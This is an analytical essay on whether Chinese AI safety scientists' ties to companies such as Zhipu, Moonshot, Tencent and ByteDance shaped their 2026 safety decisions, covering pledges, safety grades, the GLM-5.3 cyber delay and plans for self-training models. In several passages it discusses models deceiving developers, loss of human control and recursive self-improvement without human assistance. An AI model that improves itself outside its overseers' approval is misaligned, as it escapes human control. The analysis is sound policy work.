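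Contact after graduation fits the dates better. Tang, Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu all spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and Tang had by then signed two statements on extreme risk. A former student who is still in touch might take advice in 2026 that nobody could have given him in 2015. It is not known whether Yang has taken such advice, and speaking at the same event as Tang is weak evidence that he has. Junior researchers also move between the university and the companies. Mo Li, a Tsinghua doctoral student, has been an intern on Moonshot's reinforcement learning team since 2025, according to Li's profile on the peer-review site OpenReview.

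### What Tsinghua teaches about safety now

Today's students are more likely to hear about extreme risk than Yang was. Tsinghua opened its College of AI in 2024 with Andrew Yao, who was already a signatory, as dean. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation there for a seminar with Yao and other AI safety experts, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

It is unclear when Tsinghua first offered a course on AI safety, or whether the Yao Class or the College of AI requires one. The Yao Class has always been strongest in the theory of computing. The teachers Tsinghua lists at Yao's institute include Duan Ran, who works on graph algorithms, a subject with little bearing on AI safety questions such as whether a model would deceive its developers.

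Students can also learn about the subject from a supervisor. He Tianxing, an assistant professor in Yao's institute and a principal investigator at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, signed the Venice statement, according to IDAIS. Unlike Moonshot's founders, a doctoral student of his today has a supervisor who has already signed a statement on extreme risk.

Any effect of this on companies will take time. Undergraduates who entered Tsinghua in autumn 2024 will graduate in 2028. A few may found companies soon afterwards, as Yao Class graduates have, but most will need years to reach a position where they can delay a release.

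### Whether ethics teaching changes what people do

Even a good course on AI safety might change what students say without changing what they do. The best evidence on this comes from a study of students' lunches. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes in California to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article on its topic, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

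The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

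Students were randomly assigned to topics, so selection can't easily explain the result. The receipts also record purchases, not just what students claimed. But they cover just over a third of the students, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had worked. The researchers also handed out vouchers as a second test of food choice and detected no effect, but few students used them.

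A follow-up by the same three researchers found a similar drop, from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. Its design was weaker because it did not randomly assign students to the lesson or the comparison group. In a separate experiment at another American college, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a talk on meat, health and the climate, and the decline in meat purchases was still visible three years later.

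Other studies are less encouraging. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the non-philosophers said they had eaten meat at their last evening meal, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing and even accepting the arguments didn't reliably change what people ate.

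A study of software developers is closer to the case of AI companies. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professionals eleven short scenarios about ethical choices at work. The researchers asked some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international computing society. The code made no detectable difference to their answers. A term of AI safety lessons involves much more than reading a code, so the study doesn't show that such lessons would also make no difference.

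An executive who wants to delay a model's release by six weeks also has to persuade colleagues who will lose money by it, whereas a student who skips the beef at lunch loses almost nothing and needs nobody's consent. Suppose five managers decide by majority vote, and each has a 20% chance of backing a delay. The delay then passes about 6% of the time. If a course had raised one manager's chance by seven points, the size of the effect on meat purchases, the delay would pass about 7% of the time. If all five had taken the course, it would pass about 13% of the time. The managers' percentages are invented, but they suggest that one well-taught graduate on a management team changes little unless he runs it.

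### Zhang Ya-Qin's laboratory with ByteDance

Joint laboratories bring scientists much closer to current models than teaching does. On 11 October 2024, ByteDance and Zhang's institute, AIR, opened a joint research centre at Tsinghua called SIA Lab. Its director is Zhou Hao of AIR and its joint director is Wang Mingxuan of ByteDance, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR established the Joint Research Center for Scalable Large Model Intelligence Technology* (2024).

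The laboratory works on training large language models. In ByteDance's announcement (2024), Zhang said that AIR would concentrate on basic and frontier research while the company would contribute user scenarios, "data, computing power, and engineering". These resources are expensive, so ByteDance evidently carries part of the cost, but neither partner published a budget. The announcement set no safety goals for the laboratory and mentioned AI safety only in a standard description of ByteDance's own research team, as one of that team's many fields.

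Zhang had attended the IDAIS meeting in Venice five weeks before the laboratory opened. His institute reported both events on its website, covering the Venice meeting in Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). The partners had probably been negotiating for months before the opening, so the meeting probably came too late to shape their agreement. But a year before, Zhang had signed the Oxford statement, which set a spending target for safety research, and a new laboratory with one of China's largest developers was an obvious place to ask for some of that money.

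The laboratory's best-known result is a method for training models to reason. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, used it on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model answers each mathematics problem 16 times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

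If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer therefore scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores and less likely to produce the others.

The model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, because every score is then zero. DAPO replaces these problems with new ones until the batch is full. It also loosens a limit on how fast an unlikely word can become more likely. The usual limit lets a word with a probability of 1% rise to 1.2% in one update, while DAPO allows 1.28%. The looser limit keeps the model trying different approaches instead of settling on one too early.

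With these and a few smaller changes, the model scored 50 points on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 30 for the basic version of the method. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same Qwen model and twice as many training steps. Discarding the uninformative problems gave the largest single gain, eight points. The experiments tested only mathematics, and nobody checked whether better reasoning also made the model better at deception or planning a cyberattack.

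The DAPO paper lists Zhang Ya-Qin as one of eight supervisors, four from AIR and four from ByteDance. Institute heads often get this credit for making a project possible, so it doesn't show how involved he was in the research. Everyone credited with the algorithm, software or data was affiliated with ByteDance, and several were also affiliated with AIR. In April 2025, ByteDance named DAPO among the foundations of its Seed1.5-Thinking model.

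This tie helped change what a frontier company does, but the change was in how well its models reason. It also shows how much contact a signatory's institute can have with a company's engineers. The same people could use the same computers to run joint tests for deception. If they published such a test and ByteDance then used it before a release, the laboratory would have introduced a safety norm to the company.

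Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, also works with companies other than ByteDance. It reports that in 2025 it worked with Alibaba Cloud and others to develop a method for training groups of agents. It also published a study with AsiaInfo, where Zhang is a director, on how useful DeepSeek's models are for telecoms networks. That study covered skills such as reasoning and planning, so it was an ordinary commercial evaluation.

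In March 2025 AIR and the company Shuimu Molecule released a new version of BioMedGPT, an openly available model for biomedical research. A year later Zhang signed the London statement, which calls for filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. Zhang has far more authority at AIR, his own institute, than at ByteDance. It would therefore be a fair test of how far the statement affects even its signatories to see whether the next version of BioMedGPT comes with a description of such a filter. Nothing suggests that BioMedGPT is dangerous, since most biomedical knowledge is unrelated to weapons.

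### The Beijing Academy of AI

Zhipu founder Tang Jie and Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin worked on the same state-backed project before their companies competed. BAAI, founded in 2018 with support from the national and Beijing governments, ran the project, called Wu Dao, which was an early Chinese effort to build very large language models. Tang led it, and Yang took part while he was still at Recurrent AI. In June 2021 BAAI presented a version with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

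The GLM paper belongs to the same period. Tang and several of the students who wrote it listed BAAI as an affiliation alongside Tsinghua. Public money also supported related research by Liu and colleagues, who thank China's national science foundation for two grants to Tang. In effect, the state helped train the leaders of two frontier companies, and the research it funded was on capabilities.

BAAI's leaders later became prominent in discussions of AI safety. Three of them signed the Beijing statement, and BAAI co-hosted the associated meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of possible Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes, places BAAI among the most promising candidates.

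Zhipu's long relationship with BAAI may help explain why Zhang Peng was there to sign. But Yang had also worked on Wu Dao, and nobody from Moonshot signed. Zhipu's ties to BAAI were stronger, since Tang had led Wu Dao and Yang had only taken part in it. Still, if working with BAAI were enough to bring a company into the safety discussion, one would expect some sign of it at Moonshot.

### Yao's institute in Shanghai

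The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao set up in 2020 with support from the city government, has hosted both kinds of work. Yang was affiliated with it when he worked on GLM and P-Tuning v2, and He Tianxing is now. The institute also co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. It is unclear whether any company helps fund it.

Yao runs the Qi Zhi Institute, so he can hire people who study deception, give them computers and let them publish what they find about any model whose weights are public. Zhang Ya-Qin would have to negotiate the same arrangement with ByteDance. Moonshot has released the weights of its Kimi K2 and K3 models, so researchers at Yang's former institute could test them without asking him.

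## What the companies have done about safety

Researchers at Yao's institute can test Moonshot's models once the weights are public, but only Moonshot can decide what to test before then. Outsiders can compare such decisions with the pledges the companies signed. Since August 2026, five Chinese developers have taken unusual steps on safety within about three months, which gives outsiders more to compare.

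### What the companies promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had announced. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had also approached other Chinese developers before the summit.

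The companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a risk as intolerable, and to plan what they would do as a model approached them. They would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below these thresholds. Each company also promised to publish its thresholds and plans in a *safety framework* by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Zhipu missed that deadline. It still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months later, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Without a published threshold, nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether a particular release broke the company's promise.

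In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. CAICT, the research body under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work on them. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 had not made such promises before, which implies that Zhipu signed both sets.

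The two sets share much of their language, and both include red-teaming for severe threats, openness about what models can and can't do, and an internal structure for managing safety. The Chinese commitments say more about protecting data and infrastructure, and they include a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But they lack the core of the Seoul text, which is the thresholds and the plan for what happens when a model reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

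A company that has kept its Seoul promises will have decided in advance whether to release a model if red-teamers find that it gives useful advice on making a pathogen. A company that signed only the domestic commitments has promised to look for such problems and to be open about the model's limitations, but it has no rule against releasing the model anyway.

The domestic pledge may still matter more inside China. The same alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs therefore has some reason to expect the promise to become a legal requirement later, whereas no Chinese regulator backed the Seoul commitments.

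### How many releases came with safety results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

Two figures from this count have been reported. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, that a published safety report accompanied only 3.6% of the releases. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the same percentage and a lower one for results available at or before launch. The figures are compatible because the 3.6% includes results that companies published after launch, so "accompanied" overstates how often a report was available when a model was released.

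| What the company published | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result that fits a specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures in the second and third rows come from subtracting the published totals. For an open-weight model, only the nine releases in the top row gave outsiders any warning in time.

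The count includes only published tests, and companies may have run others that they didn't publish. It also gives every release the same weight, from a small experimental model in 2021 to a flagship in 2026. Developers often release several versions of one system, as Tencent did in August 2026 with Hy4 preview and a compressed copy of it. If SemiAnalysis counted such versions separately, the percentage makes the companies look worse than a count of distinct systems would.

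The figure may also make the companies' safety work look better than it is. A "safety-evaluation result" can mean a test of whether a chatbot insults people or discusses forbidden topics, which has little to do with extreme risks such as weapons or loss of control. The share of releases with published results on extreme risks can be no higher than this figure, and may be lower.

The total shows how little the promises of openness had produced by September 2026. But it runs from 2021, so readers can't tell from it whether companies published more after they signed their pledges.

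### The grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, in its Summer 2026 index. Seven reviewers looked at evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. They graded each company in each area from A+ to F against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0.

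| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, summer 2026 | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Overall, winter 2025 | D | D− | D | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | B |
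| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ |

Zhipu got an F for governance in the same summer that a signatory was running the company. The reviewers found no clear governance structure and no channel for whistleblowers. They described Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. But they attributed its rating more to Chinese regulation than to its own initiative, and called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". They made the same criticism of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

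The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, with lower scores than Zhipu and Alibaba, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey. This counts slightly in its favour, and may also have raised its marks by giving reviewers more to credit.

The panel included Zeng Yi, who has signed IDAIS statements, and Stuart Russell, who helped start the series. A bad grade is one of the few ways a scientist can put pressure on a company without holding a post there. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies more harshly or more leniently than his colleagues did. The evidence also stops on 3 June, before the companies' most interesting decisions.

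### Zhipu delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

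According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, engineers started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the *post-training*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. The company was worried because, as engineers did more post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
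| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

Zhipu's card describes these gains as "emergent", which suggests they were unintended. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Both accounts can be right, because the model improved modestly at finding vulnerabilities and far more at exploiting them. The larger gain may have surprised Zhipu, but a company that trains a model to find vulnerabilities should expect some improvement at exploiting them too.

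The delay fits the London statement of April 2026, which called on developers to give trusted defenders a head start and to postpone a release where necessary. Zhipu also had reasons to keep the model's abilities. It claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

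Zhipu's restriction lasted only two weeks, however. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of cyberattacks. A company can't do the same if it releases its models' weights. Zhipu conceded that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once it released the weights. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

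It is also hard to tell what the two weeks achieved. Zhipu's card gives scores for how well the model attacks software, but not for how often it refuses to, and it includes no results from the partners' review. The delay made the model safer if the partners found a serious problem and the engineers fixed it, but the public record would look the same if they found nothing, or found something Zhipu couldn't fix in time. A safety framework would have helped, because it would have specified which results should stop a release.

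How much the delay cost Zhipu depends on who had to wait. If ordinary customers couldn't use GLM-5.3, the company gave up two weeks of sales of its best model. If they could use it through Zhipu's servers, the delay cost much less and may even have helped the company, since nobody else could host the model and undercut its price. The announcement was also good advertising, because it publicized that Zhipu had beaten the leading American models on CyberGym.

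Even so, this is the closest a signatory has come to holding back a finished model while competitors released theirs. The signatory, Zhang Peng, ran the company involved, which gave up at least some time. It is unclear whether he would have done this without other pressures. By July, the Commerce Ministry had reportedly discussed export controls on models with Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

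Zhipu was less careful with a smaller release, GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter relative of the main model. The public was using it under the name "Ox Alpha" before Zhipu identified itself as the developer. Until then, users couldn't look up who had developed the model or what the developer had tested.

### What Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba did

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

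Moonshot doubled the new model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor and is still far better at hacking. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Zhipu measured the predecessor, Kimi K3, at 80% on CyberGym, so the test on which it scored 33% was probably harder.

Removing training data suits open weights better than monitoring or identity checks do, because the model lacks the knowledge until somebody trains it back in. The drawback for the company is lower scores on these tests, since developers advertise those scores. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the launch, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

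Tencent changed course within three months. In August it published the weights of an unfinished version of its Hy4 model, and in the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, it told users that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". Releasing early is a sensible way to learn that a model takes too long over easy questions, but a bad way to learn that it helps people attack power stations, because the people who discover that have no reason to report it.

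When Tencent (2026) launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to release a system card and the weights in the following days. The 81-page system card includes outside evaluations of frontier risks. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations before. Tencent said it had trained the model on defensive security data. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) adds that the company limited cybersecurity material to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

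Of all the decisions, this one comes closest to the norm that outsiders should be able to check a developer's claims. Tencent announced the model before the card, which was not ideal, and by SemiAnalysis's stricter measure Hy4 might not count as a release with results at launch. But for an open model, publishing the weights is the step that can't be undone, and Tencent planned to release the card at around the same time. The weights of the August version had been public for months by then.

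DeepSeek hired outsiders to examine whether people could lose control of one of its models, V4 Pro. Thorbecke reports this in one sentence of a column, without naming the assessor or giving the result, so we can't tell whether the assessment was demanding or changed anything. Loss of control was the right risk to examine, because it is the danger behind the Beijing red lines and companies have tested for it much less than for offensive language. But Zhipu was already comparing GLM-5.3 with a version of V4 Pro in mid-August. If the assessment took place in the autumn, it came too late to delay that version.

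Outside researchers don't need DeepSeek's consent to test its models. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of a loss of human control had already begun to appear. But an assessor hired by the developer can examine a model before release and read the training records.

Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Keeping a model closed lets Alibaba watch for misuse, block users and correct mistakes, but it also makes customers pay Alibaba instead of running the model themselves. Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed looks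 more like its usual business practice than a new safety decision.

ByteDance created a safety department, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the name alone doesn't show what the department will do. Its publications about the next Doubao model will be more informative.

### Self-training and the Beijing red line

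In July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3, Tang Jie wrote to Zhipu's employees about a new programme called "Touch High". TechNode, which summarises a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, says the programme puts research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales. Tang named four technical priorities:

- tasks that take a long time to complete
- autonomous agent systems
- "fully self-training"
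- "extreme safety governance"

In English, the last phrase could mean either governing extreme risks or governing safety extremely well. But Tang also called *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a model reaches its decisions internally, a major direction for safety research, which suggests he was thinking about how models behave. He was writing to staff, not investors, so the letter is a somewhat better guide to his plans than a prospectus, although the founder of a famous company must expect such letters to leak.

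The third priority raises a difficulty because, under the red line that Zhang Peng signed in Beijing, no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Tang later endorsed such red lines in Venice.

Whether "fully self-training" crosses the line depends on how much the engineers still do. In a mild version, the model writes its own practice problems and marks its own answers, while engineers choose the method, start each run and decide whether to keep the result. This version satisfies both conditions, but a model that retrained itself without being asked would satisfy neither.

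The most likely version lies somewhere in between. Zhipu might, for example, make 100 changes to its training process in a year, with its engineers devising 90 and the model ten. Two years later the model might devise all 100, run the experiments and write a summary of each, which an engineer would read before clicking "approve". The company would still have explicit human approval but would no longer have human assistance in any ordinary sense. The word "fully" in Tang's letter suggests this outcome. The Beijing text requires both approval and assistance, so, taken literally, a company that achieved full self-training would break the red line even if a person approved every step.

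This reading faces two reasonable objections. First, the scientists in Beijing were probably concerned about a system escaping its developers' control, and an engineer who can refuse a change still has the final say. Second, "self-training" is an established term for a model learning from its own output, and researchers used it long before runaway improvement was a common concern. Tang may have meant little more than that. But the first objection holds only if the engineer properly assesses each change before approving it. An engineer who has 20 minutes to judge a change he didn't devise, and whose competitors are moving faster, will usually approve it.

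The wording of the red line creates another problem, because it covers what a system is able to do as well as what its developer lets it do. Zhipu can require approval only on its own computers, so a stranger could download the weights, rent servers and tell the model to improve a copy of itself without approval. If Zhipu ever publishes a model that can do this well, its internal rules will no longer matter much.

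GLM-5.3 is probably some way from that point. PostTrainBench, one of the tests in its card, measures how well an AI agent can improve another language model by training it. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.2. The agent trains only small models, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could improve itself. But Zhipu is measuring a closely related skill, and it presents a higher score as good news. The card doesn't indicate any score at which the company would stop.

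Thorbecke reports that later in 2026 Tang called for international cooperation on AI systems that can improve themselves, to make them safe "for all the world" and not only for one country. This is consistent with his letter, because someone can believe that self-improving AI is coming, want his company to build it and also want governments to agree on rules. A company that stopped alone would probably fall behind.

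But neither statement commits Zhipu to wait for the cooperation. The Future of Life Institute noticed the same gap in the American companies, which said they would support a pause if their competitors in several countries all stopped at once and verifiably. Such conditions are easy to accept when nobody expects them to be met. Tang could make his position more convincing without waiting for a treaty if Zhipu published who must approve changes a model proposes, how often those people refuse, and what result on a self-improvement test would lead Zhipu to keep the weights private.

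Tencent is pursuing the same goal without a signatory among its leaders. It said that Hy4 preview had helped develop itself by proposing training methods, running experiments and feeding the results into further rounds, and called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The model also improved the software that runs it, raising the amount of work the system handled by 31.8%. In November Tencent announced that Hy4 was "advancing into the next stage", in which it had improved the training infrastructure for smaller models of the same design.

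None of this clearly crosses the Beijing line either, as long as Tencent's engineers approve the work and take part in it. The two companies differ more in what they have said about their work than in the work itself. Zhipu's leaders signed a limit on self-improvement and now want to approach it, while nobody from Tencent signed anything. If signing restrained Zhipu, it should be noticeably more reluctant than Tencent, but Tang's letter shows no sign of that. Outsiders can still hold the signature against Zhipu if it goes further.

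### Whether closer ties go with better records

The table lists the nine companies that SemiAnalysis studied, roughly from the closest tie to the weakest. The order is a judgement, which assumes that a signatory who runs a company matters more than one who works for it, and that either matters more than a former teacher. The last column lists the decisions that Thorbecke and Concordia AI mention.

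| Company | Closest tie to a signatory | Index grade, summer 2026 | Safety decision, August–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Chief executive and another co-founder are signatories | D− (0.88) | Held back weights for two weeks; early access for security partners |
| StepFun | A co-founder is a signatory | Not graded | None mentioned |
| ByteDance | Its head of research signed in 2024; joint laboratory with Zhang Ya-Qin's institute | Not graded | New safety department |
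| Moonshot | Tang Jie taught two of the founders | Not graded | Removed cyberattack material from training data |
| Tencent | Chief AI scientist studied in Andrew Yao's programme | Not graded | 81-page system card with outside evaluations |
| Baidu | Zhang Ya-Qin was president until 2019 | Not graded | None mentioned |
| Alibaba | None direct; a researcher on its ethics committee also works at Tsinghua | D− (0.87) | New guardrails; most powerful version closed |
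| DeepSeek | None documented | F (0.47) | Outside assessment of loss of control |
| MiniMax | None documented | Not graded | None mentioned |

Companies with closer ties to safety scientists do tend to make more safety promises. Zhipu, which has the closest tie, was the only one to accept the Seoul commitments at the summit. Ties are much less clearly related to what companies do. Tencent has a weak tie but has published the most about its model's risks. Zhipu accepted a delay but published far less about what it found, and it has yet to deliver the framework it promised in Seoul. One of StepFun's founders is a signatory, but the company has made no comparable decision.

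The Index grades follow the order of the ties, with Zhipu first, Alibaba second and DeepSeek last. But three companies can finish in only six orders, so luck would produce this one a sixth of the time. The gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is also tiny. If one of the seven reviewers had marked Zhipu one step lower throughout, say D instead of D+, its score would have dropped by about 0.04 and Alibaba would have overtaken it.

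Zhipu, StepFun and ByteDance have each had a signatory in a senior post, while the other six companies have weaker ties or none. Five companies made the autumn decisions on Thorbecke's list, including one of the three with close ties and four of the other six. If ByteDance's new department also counts, the share is two-thirds in both groups.

The result would have been hardly more informative if all three companies with close ties had been among the five, because five companies picked at random from the nine would include all three about 12% of the time. Only a much starker pattern would be difficult to put down to luck. For example, if only three companies had acted, the chance of their being the three with close ties would be 1 in 84. Even then, selection could explain the match.

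Counting also gives very different decisions equal weight. A two-week delay, a cut in hacking ability and an 81-page report each meet a different norm, and there is no obvious way to compare them. Someone who cares most about open weights would rank Moonshot first, while someone more concerned with outside scrutiny would choose Tencent. The list also depends on what journalists noticed, so if StepFun had quietly cancelled a dangerous model, the table would still show that it did nothing.

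The dates may be better evidence than the ranking of whether these ties shape company decisions. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie had been signatories since 2024, and Yao Shunyu had been in charge of Tencent's models since before the spring. These ties did not change in the summer of 2026, but Zhipu and Tencent both changed their release practices between August and November. So did Moonshot, which has weaker ties than Zhipu, and DeepSeek, which has no documented tie. Unchanged ties can't by themselves explain why several companies changed their practices in the same few months, though they could still have affected what each company chose to do.

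## Whether the ties or something else explain the changes

Ties formed years ago could still have shaped what companies did in 2026. A rule to delay dangerous models asks nothing of a company until it has a dangerous model, so advice that an executive accepted in 2024 could have had its first visible effect in the summer of 2026. But to credit the signatories with one of that year's decisions, one has to accept five premises:

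1. The signatories want companies, and not only governments, to follow the safety norms.
2. Their ties reach people who decide what a company tests and releases.
3. Those people give the scientists' views on safety some weight.
4. The scientists use that standing to ask for something.
5. A decision came out differently as a result.

A signatory runs Zhipu, so the middle three are true there almost by definition, and only the last is in serious doubt. Any of the five can be false for a professor outside the company.

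### What the signatories want and whom they reach

The London statement is the best evidence for the first premise, because it lists duties for developers. Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin also co-wrote an article on managing extreme AI risks, published in *Science* in May 2024. The summary in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) begins with companies shifting their focus to general systems that can act and pursue goals on their own. The three scientists therefore see company decisions as a source of the danger.

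Still, the signatories address governments more often than companies. Tsinghua AIR summarised the London statement for Chinese readers as a call for countries to work together against the threats. Xue also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that described AI safety as a global public good, according to Singer and colleagues. Economists use that term for things that private companies have too little reason to supply, which suggests that states should act. A scientist who wants the law to make companies test their models also wants companies to test them, so the premise still holds. But the signatories may prefer to spend their time persuading ministries.

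The clearest evidence for the second premise outside Zhipu is a meeting that CnAISDA held in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Yao, Bengio and two other Turing Award winners attended. CAICT led the launch of new company commitments there, together with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another CnAISDA member, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The new text added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks to the domestic pledge of December 2024. CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing.

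One of the scientists' concerns thus passed through their own network into a company pledge. However, companies can leave such pledges to their public affairs staff, and the engineers who schedule a release may never read them. This objection is weaker at a founder-run start-up, where a single conversation can reach the person who decides. Companies may also have signed to please the industry ministry, which CAICT belongs to.

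### Whether executives listen and scientists ask

The third premise has the least support. CMLKevin and Sarah Sun run a Chinese AI safety community whose students often work at the companies. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026), they estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told them that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that most people consider slowing down too costly. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are seeking funding to fill it, but they also need the companies' goodwill, which discourages exaggeration.

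A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, described the pressure to keep going in a blog post that spread widely in September 2026. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and expected AI to be just as good at it within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates Liu's reason for continuing anyway, which was that other companies' models would advance regardless. Liu doesn't decide when DeepSeek releases a model, but a chief executive could use the same reasoning to reject a professor's request for a delay.

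Executives may also accept only some of the scientists' worries. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match people but not far surpass them. Someone with that view has good reason to worry about hackers and much less reason to worry about extinction. This fits the autumn's decisions fairly well, since Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent took precautions against cyberattacks. The exception was DeepSeek's assessment of loss of control. An executive who doesn't share Yao's fear of a new species might still take his advice on cyberattacks.

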